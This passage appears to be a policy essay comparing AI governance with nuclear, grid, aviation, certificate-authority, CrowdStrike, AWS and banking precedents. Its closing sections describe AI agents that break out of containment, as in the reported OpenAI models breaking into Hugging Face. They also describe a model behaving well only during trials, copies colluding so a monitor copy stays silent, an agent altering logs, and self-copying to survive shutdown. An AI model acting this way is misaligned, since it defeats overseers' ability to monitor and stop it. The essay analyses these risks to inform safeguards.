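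The likely reason is that a shutdown costs a competitive owner a lot of money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Hausman cites fuel and other running costs of about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for a reactor and 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. If the fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, the reactor's owner loses about $450,000 each day the reactor is off. A regulated utility could often pass much of this loss to its customers, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

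However, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment. The evidence that competition improved safety is therefore disputed, but neither side found that competition made these reactors less safe.

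Hausman's explanation also depends on strict regulation. Hausman writes in a summary for the London School of Economics that the result might not hold if the regulator could no longer close unsafe plants, and that the data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An owner about to close a plant anyway might skip repairs, because it would have little future profit to protect. A struggling AI company could have the same reason to take risks.

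The comparison with AI is weakest on what a fault costs the owner. If a reactor's safety equipment breaks, the NRC's standards require the plant to stop, so the owner loses money even if nobody has been hurt. A misaligned model can keep earning money for its developer while it misleads people. The FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend dangerous models would put AI developers in a position more like a reactor owner's.

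### The blackout of 2003

Electricity companies that share a grid can harm one another much faster than nuclear operators can. Suppose three power lines can each carry 100 units and are each carrying 70. If one touches an overgrown tree and switches off, its load moves to the other two, which must then carry 105 each. They switch off as well, and the overload spreads to other lines, including those of companies that trimmed their trees.

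On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to up to 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that American and Canadian investigators traced the blackout to operator error, line maintenance problems and a shortage of the reactive power that keeps voltage steady, all in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy.

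An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), already wrote standards to prevent such failures, but compliance was voluntary. Each company paid for all of its own maintenance but bore only part of the cost of a blackout. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported that investigators found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The companies therefore knew about the danger and had suffered from it together, but some still did not follow the standards.

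The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that the blackout had been preventable. It recommended above all that governments make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also recommended that NERC's funding be independent of the companies it oversaw. In 2005 Congress authorised mandatory standards in the United States, and NERC now enforces them under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The reform centralised enforcement more than knowledge, because the industry still supplies much of the expertise for writing the standards.

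AI developers resemble electricity companies more in their incentives than in how they are connected, since they don't share a grid and one company's faulty model doesn't automatically overload another's. A developer that spends less on security keeps the savings, while a company like Hugging Face may bear the cost of a break-in. Voluntary standards are least effective at preventing such cuts, and the White House accord is still voluntary.

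### Texas in February 2021

Mandatory standards help only if they cover the problem that occurs. In February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas and nearby states. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable in Texas for more than two days, equal to nearly half of that year's record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Grid operators across the affected region had to cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand to keep the system from collapsing. In Texas, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

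The owners of power plants had an organic incentive to prepare, since a plant that kept running could sell electricity at very high prices. But that incentive can be too weak. Suppose winter equipment costs a plant $1 million a year, and a severe freeze happens once every ten years. A freeze costs an unprepared plant $6 million in lost sales and its customers $100 million. The plant expects to save only $600,000 a year by preparing, so it doesn't, although preparing would save the plant and its customers a combined $10.6 million a year.

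After a freeze in 2011, investigators had already recommended better preparation, but the recommendations "were not acted on", as FERC's chairman admitted in Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*. The 2021 inquiry called for mandatory winter standards and found that this was the fourth time in a decade that cold weather had endangered the power supply by stopping generators, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. A central authority existed throughout that decade, but its unenforced advice had little effect.

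Texas also has its own grid, with only small links to its neighbours. A cascade like the one in 2003 can't easily spread into or out of it, but the same separation limited how much electricity Texas could import during the freeze. Better links to neighbouring states would not have solved the whole problem, because the cold caused shortages there too, and Texas would have needed power from further away.

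Getting electricity from many different plants did not help much either. The cold affected more than 1,000 generating units, and 57% of them ran on gas, mostly with fuel supply problems. This was a common-cause failure, since plants with different owners depended on the same frozen supply system. The users of ten AI models could face a similar problem if all ten ran in data centres that lost power together.

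### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

Aviation has had a powerful central regulator for decades, but the regulator cannot do all the checking itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of American airliner, and Congress requires it to delegate some of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives therefore do some of the certification work for the FAA. They know the aircraft better than most outsiders, but Boeing pays their salaries.

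The Boeing 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017 with a new program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, which made that sensor a single point of failure. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty signal led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

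Boeing had strong commercial reasons to care about safety, since a crash can drive away passengers and airlines. But it was also competing with Airbus, which had already launched a more fuel-efficient rival. The House Transportation Committee's preliminary findings (2020) described production pressures that had put safety at risk, faulty assumptions about MCAS, inherent conflicts of interest among the authorised representatives, and the concealment of crucial information from the FAA, customers and pilots. Passengers could hardly punish Boeing for a design fault it had not disclosed to the pilots.

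The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX blamed the company's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The plane had met the official requirements, and the committee's chairman told Good Morning America that the problem was that "it was compliant and not safe".

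Not everybody blamed delegation. A panel of outside safety experts found the certification process effective and opposed dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel could point to aviation's excellent overall record, while the committee's report came from the staff of its Democratic majority. The two positions can be reconciled, since delegation may work well for thousands of routine checks but badly for a new feature whose risks the manufacturer has a reason to play down.

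Having several national regulators helped after the second crash, because China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Before the crashes, however, those regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's original judgement, so having several of them had added little independent checking.

AI developers have even more control over their own approval than Boeing had. An American developer can usually release a model without a regulator's permission, and it designs most of the safety tests itself. Outside evaluators may bring some independence but, like the FAA with Boeing's aircraft, they usually understand a new model less well than the company that wants to sell it.

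### Learning from other people's accidents

Airlines compete for passengers but share much of what they learn about accidents. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, while the FAA makes the rules. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The NRC does both jobs for nuclear power, so its investigators may have to criticise rules that their own agency wrote.

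Investigators can learn only from accidents that have already happened. The industry and the government founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to prevent others. An FAA presentation lists Boeing and Airbus among the team's members, along with airline associations, pilots' unions and government agencies. The members agree on safety measures by consensus and adopt them voluntarily. The team reduced the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% over ten years, according to the FAA (2016).

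Its members then needed information about less obvious dangers. Suppose a confusing approach to an airport produces a near miss once every 100,000 landings. An airline that lands there 20,000 times a year would see one every five years and might blame the pilot. Ten such airlines would together see two a year, and if they pooled their records, the pattern would soon be clear.

A shared system called ASIAS has done this since 2007. It began with seven airlines, according to ASIAS, although MITRE says only four agreed to share data at first. More than 220 operators now take part. The system removes details that identify individual operators, as NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing* explains, so an airline can report a problem without revealing it to customers. At Denver's airport, for example, aircraft can now approach one runway at a slight angle, which reduces collision alerts involving aircraft on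 the next runway.

The FAA encourages honest reporting by focusing on fixing problems, but it still punishes recklessness, repeated failures and falsification. If it punished honest mistakes in the same way, a pilot who admitted one might lose a licence they could have kept by hiding it.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, and credits much of this to data sharing. Better aircraft and training probably contributed too, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of sharing alone. But the data-sharing programme shows that competitors can learn from each other without merging.

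AI developers could similarly pool reports of models trying to deceive their testers or escape from test environments. Anonymous reports would also spare careful companies the bad publicity that the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules could bring them. But anonymity would be harder to achieve among five AI developers than among 220 aircraft operators, because staff could often guess whose model was involved in an unusual incident. Companies might also hold back reports that revealed how their newest systems worked.

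### When companies police themselves

The four groups of companies differ in ways that help explain why self-policing worked better for some than for others.

| | Does one company's failure threaten the rest? | Can others see failures? | Are there few members? | Can an authority punish a careless company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear operators after 1979 | Yes, through the closure of all plants | Shutdowns, yes; bad management, through INPO | Yes | Yes, by closing its plant |
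| Electricity companies before 2003 | Yes, if they share a grid | Blackouts, yes; poor maintenance, often not | No | Not for breaking NERC's voluntary standards |
| Airlines that share safety data | Partly, through public fear of flying | Crashes, yes; near misses, if somebody reports them | No | Yes, through the FAA |
| Frontier AI developers in December 2026 | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Only to a limited extent |

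Electricity companies faced a shared danger and their failures were obvious, but voluntary standards still did not prevent the blackout. Airlines cooperate successfully even though there are many of them. This suggests that a credible threat of punishment matters more than having few members, although three industries are too few to settle the question.

AI developers most clearly meet the condition of being few in number. Their chief executives could meet in one room to compare safety records, as nuclear executives do. But INPO began with every company that could ruin the industry's reputation, whereas an American body for AI would leave out Chinese developers. Such a body would also have little influence over people who modify open-weight models.

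AI developers are less certain to suffer from one another's accidents. A catastrophe could kill their staff and customers along with everyone else, and a smaller disaster might lead governments to stop frontier training everywhere. So far, though, incidents have had milder consequences for competitors. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Google went on to release new models. If developers expect to gain customers from a rival's accident, they have less reason to help prevent it.

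Outsiders can see some AI failures but not others. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it. Similarly, a reactor's owner can't hide a sudden shutdown, because meters record how much electricity the reactor sends to the grid. But no meter shows whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developer, and even OpenAI's own monitoring had a flaw that could have hidden an agent's actions.

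Governments have some power to punish AI developers, but much less than the NRC has over reactors. The European Union and California can fine them, but in the United States the power to suspend a dangerous model has only been proposed in a bill. Insurers could add to the pressure by refusing to cover careless developers, as Devanney says they do in nuclear power, but only if developers needed the insurance to operate.

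AI developers also compete for customers, which gives them a reason for secrecy that nuclear operators mostly lacked. A utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to maintain a pump without losing business, because neither could take the other's customers and so, in Gan's terms, there was no prize for finishing first. An AI laboratory that explains how it made a model more reliable may help a rival build a better product. A body like INPO would therefore find it easier to get developers to share incident reports and security methods than the training techniques that affect alignment most directly.

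## What do the internet, cloud computing and finance show?

Websites, cloud services and banks resemble AI more closely than power stations do, because they can take on millions of customers quickly and most of those customers cannot check how carefully the provider works. Some of their failures also show what a company loses afterwards and whether its customers leave.

### Hundreds of keys to every website

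When someone opens their bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. The evidence is a certificate, a digital document signed by a company or public body called a certificate authority. Each browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

In 2011 there were hundreds of certificate authorities, and almost any of them could sign a certificate for almost any site. If 200 authorities each had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18%. Buying a certificate from the most careful authority gave a bank little protection, because a thief could break into the least careful one and make a certificate in the bank's name. It also did not help a site owner to stop buying from a careless authority, because browsers would still accept that authority's signature on a false certificate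 for the owner's site.

Security failed at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines.

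One of the certificates covered Google's sites. In August somebody used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users, which could have exposed their messages and passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several can share an address. These people had not chosen DigiNotar, and Google did not buy its certificates from the company.

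DigiNotar had discovered the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about but did not tell the browser makers. The break-in became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the first false certificate, after Google's browser, Chrome, warned a user in Iran that DigiNotar was not on its list of authorities that could vouch for Google's sites. Audits had not solved the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard.

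### The browser makers' response

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify it, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using some of them. Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the list that Windows uses, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011). Google also stopped trusting DigiNotar, which filed for bankruptcy that September, as SecurityWeek reported.

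Another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates earlier that year, but it had reported them at once and Mozilla had kept it on the list. The different treatment gave every authority a reason to report its mistakes. One person who commented on Mozilla's announcement argued that removing Comodo would only teach authorities to hide theirs. Others thought Comodo had got away with repeated failures, and one called it too big to fail.

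A powerful customer also won DigiNotar a brief reprieve. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, believed that the intruder had not reached them and asked Mozilla for an exemption. Mozilla agreed, then withdrew the exemption a few days later, after the government's own audit led it to change its assessment.

A commenter complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent customers of DigiNotar would suffer. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that no certificate authority had a right to Mozilla's trust, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He added that DigiNotar charged about a thousand euros for a certificate, so price competition could not explain its poor security.

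### Public logs of certificates

The browser makers had removed one careless authority, but they still had no good way to find the next. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which they published in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt and undertakes to publish the certificate soon, normally within a day.
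3. The website presents these receipts along with its certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if they are missing.
4. Site owners search the logs for certificates in their own names that they never ordered.

Operators can add entries to a log but cannot secretly change old ones. Software calculates a short fingerprint from all the entries, and anyone who has kept an earlier fingerprint can check that the log still contains everything it did then. Under this system, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in a log, where Google could find it, or present it without receipts, in which case browsers would have refused it.

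In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. After further problems, Google and Mozilla decided in 2017 to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor. The process lasted until late 2018, whereas browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. Far more websites depended on Symantec, and an immediate ban would have broken many of them. Even a gatekeeper that can exclude anyone therefore has reason to hesitate before excluding a very large company.

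This remedy spreads monitoring among site owners because only Google, for example, knows for certain which certificates Google has ordered. A central inspector would have to ask every site owner in the world. But the remedy concentrates the power to exclude certificate authorities, because most users would never have removed DigiNotar themselves. One commenter guessed that 90% of people click past certificate warnings.

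The two parts also depend on each other. An authority has little reason to publish evidence of its own mistakes unless browsers reject the certificates it hides. And if each authority could decide whom to trust, one of them could undo a ban. Mozilla's first attempt to exclude DigiNotar had this weakness. Another authority's signature could have made DigiNotar's certificates valid again, so Mozilla had to mark them as explicitly untrusted (Mozilla, 2011).

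Concentrating power in browser makers also creates a conflict of interest. Google makes the most widely used browser and has run a certificate authority since 2017, so it could in principle be stricter with its competitors than with itself. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep their own lists of trusted authorities, and outsiders can use the certificate logs to compare how Google treats different authorities.

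### One file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American company, sold the same security software, Falcon, to airlines and hospitals. No government told them to use it, and CrowdStrike had several strong competitors. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect attacks early but an error can crash the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a small file to help its security software, Falcon, recognise a new kind of attack. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When it looked for the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon had never needed to look there.

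CrowdStrike had not tried the file on a small group of customers first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much greater than this percentage suggests because many of the machines belonged to organisations running critical services. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and waited for reports, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

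The customers had created this single point of failure through separate and mostly sensible decisions. Suppose 100 hospitals can choose between two security companies, each with a 1% chance every year of sending out a disastrous update. A hospital's own risk is 1% whichever it chooses. If all the hospitals choose the same company, they have a 1% chance each year of all losing their computers on the same day. If they split evenly, one half or the other loses its computers in about 2% of years, but the unaffected half can usually take the other's patients. A hospital that considers only its own computers has no reason to pick the less popular company, even though doing so would make the region safer.

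### Did CrowdStrike's customers leave?

The outage gave CrowdStrike strong reasons to change how it worked. It began to release such files in stages, let customers choose where and when to install them, and hired two outside firms to review its code. It also faced legal claims, including a lawsuit from Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. If such caps hold, a supplier pays for only a small part of the harm. Delta's stranded passengers were not party to the contract.

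Few customers seem to have left. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a gross retention rate of 97% in June 2025, meaning it kept $97 of every $100 of recurring revenue from existing customers, before counting any extra products they bought. Management gave the same figure in March 2026 and said that extra purchases raised the total to $115, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. CrowdStrike also reported that annual recurring revenue had grown by 24% to $5.25 billion by the end of January 2026. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was 28% higher than a year earlier, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*.

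These figures come from the company and can't show how fast it would have grown without the outage. Some customers had multi-year contracts, and CrowdStrike offered extra products as compensation. Staying could also be reasonable, since CrowdStrike had fixed this fault and a competitor's software might contain an undiscovered one. Still, a company that crashed 8.5 million computers kept nearly all of its business, so the threat of customers leaving was weak even though every customer could see what had gone wrong.

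The outage did not make the market less concentrated either. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company whose customers include half of the 500 largest American companies, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026). Regulators and Zscaler's shareholders still have to approve the deal. The analyst Madelein van der Hout says in TechCentral.ie's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9bn amid turbulent threat environment* that CrowdStrike's "whole strategy is consolidation".

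Many customers want consolidation too. The Paypers' *CrowdStrike to buy Zscaler in all-stock deal* reports that they are trying to use fewer security providers. A single supplier is easier to manage, and software that monitors both a company's computers and its network traffic may catch attacks that separate products would miss. Investors were less keen on the purchase, and CrowdStrike's shares fell by around 9% on the day. But TechRadar's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler in bumper $44 billion deal* notes that the shares were still worth more than twice as much as before the outage.

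### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, divides its data centres into regions and each region into zones, so that a fire in one zone need not affect the others. But zones in the same region can share software. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in shared software made DynamoDB, a database service, unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

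Programs find a service like DynamoDB by looking up its internet address. One AWS program regularly wrote plans that listed the current addresses, and three identical programs in different zones put these plans into effect. Having three was meant to keep the system working if one failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened instead:

1. One of the three programs fell far behind while it was applying an old plan.
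2. A second program applied a newer plan and started to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow program replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked whether its plan was current, but only before the delay.
4. The second program deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database.

New connections to the database failed for almost three hours. Servers already running kept working, but the system for starting new ones depended on the database. When the database came back, this system had more work than it could finish before its requests expired, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

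The AWS outage could affect even customers in other regions. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, relied on a system in Virginia to identify some of its users, so those users could not run queries, wherever their data was stored. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and many of its users had probably never thought about whose computers it ran on. A company that doesn't use AWS can still have to stop work if its payment processor does.

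AWS apologised, switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could make repairs, and published its detailed account within days. Its policy is to publish such accounts after major failures and keep them online for at least five years. Competitors' engineers can use them to look for similar faults in their own systems.

InfoQ (2025) reported that customers discussed leaving public cloud services or spreading their systems over several regions. But AWS's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 24% higher than a year earlier, so there was no obvious exodus. If an outage costs an online shop $50,000 and happens once every five years, avoiding it is worth only $10,000 a year, which would rarely pay for a complete second system at another cloud company. AWS usually compensates customers with a credit on their bill and does not pay for their lost sales.

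### Does competition make banks reckless?

The outages show how weak the threat of exit can be, but they reveal little about how many suppliers a market should have. Economists have studied that question in banking for decades and have two opposing theories.

Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition makes banks less careful because it reduces the future profits they would lose by failing. Suppose a bank can earn $10 million this year from safe loans or $15 million from risky ones. The risky loans carry a 10% chance that the bank fails, in which case its owners earn nothing this year and lose all later profits. Choosing the risky loans raises expected profit this year from $10 million to $13.5 million but reduces expected later profits by a tenth.

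The owners gain from the gamble if those future profits are worth less than $35 million. A bank with a local monopoly might have $100 million in future profits to lose and choose the safe loans, while one in a crowded market might have only $20 million to lose and choose the risky ones. Depositors have little reason to object to risky loans if the government insures their money. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners had reason to worry about the bank failing.

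John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that borrowers choose risks too. Suppose a business borrows $100 for a year. It can invest in a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that has a 40% chance of returning $140 and otherwise returns nothing. If the risky project fails, the business goes bankrupt and the bank loses its money.

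| Interest rate | Business's profit from the safe project | Expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 | $14 |
| 10% | $10 | $12 |

The business chooses the safe project at 5% interest and the risky one at 10%. A monopoly that charges high rates may therefore end up with riskier borrowers, while competition lowers rates and makes borrowers more careful.

American bank deregulation offered a way to test these ideas. Many states restricted where banks could open branches, then relaxed the rules at different times, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (1996), Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan compared states before and after the change. Annual growth in income per person rose by 0.51 to 1.19 percentage points in states that allowed more branches. They attributed this to better lending, because the amount of lending had not clearly increased. In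 a 1998 study, they found that loan losses fell sharply after deregulation, apparently because better banks gained market share from worse ones.

Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017). They studied the later removal of barriers between states, and used each bank's distance from the banks that could now enter its market to estimate how much competition it faced. Banks that faced more competition earned less and took more risk, as Keeley had predicted.

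These findings are compatible, because competition can move customers to better banks and also make each bank less cautious. Competition will move customers to better AI developers only where customers can recognise them. It should reduce caution most in a developer that is running out of money. Similarly, in Gan's model of racing labs, the labs race harder when the prize for leading is large compared with what each already has to lose.

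### One clearing house between all the banks

Banks can also cause one another to fail through debt. If bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million and C owes A $100 million, the failure of one can stop the others from paying, even though the debts cancel out.

A central clearing house prevents this by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Each bank then has a single position with the clearing house, which in this example is zero. The clearing house takes a deposit from each member, and a larger one if the member's trades are riskier. If a member fails, the clearing house covers the losses first from that member's deposit and contribution to a common fund, then from some of its own money, and finally from the other members' contributions. Members therefore have a financial reason to want strict rules for one another.

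Central clearing worked well when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The London clearing house LCH wound up Lehman's interest-rate contracts, which had a face value of $9 trillion, without using the other members' money. Governments later required banks to put many more of their trades through clearing houses.

But central clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing house. In 2018 a Norwegian trader lost so much betting on electricity prices that Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm had to take about €107 million from its members' common fund. The members survived, but the failure of a much larger clearing house could hit most major banks on the same day.

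AI developers could set up a similar common fund for accidents and charge riskier developers more. However, nobody can yet measure the risk of a misaligned model nearly as well as a clearing house can measure the risk of a bank's trades, which it can recalculate every day from market prices.

### When the company under review pays the reviewer

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but from about 1970 the agencies charged the companies that issued the debt. An issuer wants a high rating and can take its business to another agency if it expects a low one.

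The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that received this rating in 2006, 83% later lost it. Errors about house prices contributed too, so how rating agencies were paid doesn't explain all of these mistakes.

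More direct evidence comes from the growth of a third large agency, Fitch. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch gained business, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Competition served the issuers, who were the agencies' customers, but not the investors who relied on the ratings.

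A hospital that reads an audit of an AI model is like an investor who reads a credit rating, and the developer that pays for the audit is like the issuer that pays for the rating. More auditors would therefore not necessarily make audits more reliable. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, much as researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories in Gujarat. The final law required only a study of the idea, and regulators never put it into practice.

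### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The certificate system is the most promising precedent for governing AI, because it lets many outsiders look for faults and gives a few gatekeepers the power to act on them. Cloud companies could be the gatekeepers for AI by refusing to run a dangerous model. But Amazon or Google would lose one of its largest customers by excluding Anthropic, whereas Mozilla lost almost nothing by excluding DigiNotar. Cloud companies also can't stop people from running an open-weight model on private machines.

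Faults in AI are harder to log, too. A false certificate is useless until somebody presents it to a browser, so the browser can require proof that the certificate is in a public log. But a model can deceive someone in a private conversation without anyone noticing. Developers could publish records of incidents and of changes to their models, but outsiders could not tell whether the records were complete.

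The most important difference is that a misaligned AI system may act on its own goals. CrowdStrike's file had no goals, so it was as likely to crash the first computers that received it as the last. A staged release works well against such a fault. If a file crashes one machine in a hundred, a trial on 1,000 machines would miss the problem only about 0.004% of the time. But a model that can recognise a trial might behave well until the trial is over, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would then add little evidence about how it behaves afterwards.

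At DigiNotar, an outsider altered the certificate servers' logs, but a misaligned AI agent with enough access could cause harm and then alter the logs itself. This makes the weakness that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring more serious than an ordinary gap in record-keeping. Records are safer on a system that the agent cannot reach, preferably one that another organisation controls.

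Amazon's identical programs caused an outage by interfering with each other. Identical copies of a misaligned model might instead work together, and a copy assigned to monitor the others might choose not to report them. Past accidents are a poor guide to this danger because they show only how often parts fail together by chance or through a shared flaw. An aligned AI system, however, could notice a failure and warn people, which no certificate or clearing house can do.

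Exclusion may also come too late. Once browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its false certificates were harmless to anyone with an up-to-date browser. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had already left the environment that was supposed to contain them. If a more capable model copied itself to other computers before anyone noticed, the copies would keep running even if its original host switched it off.
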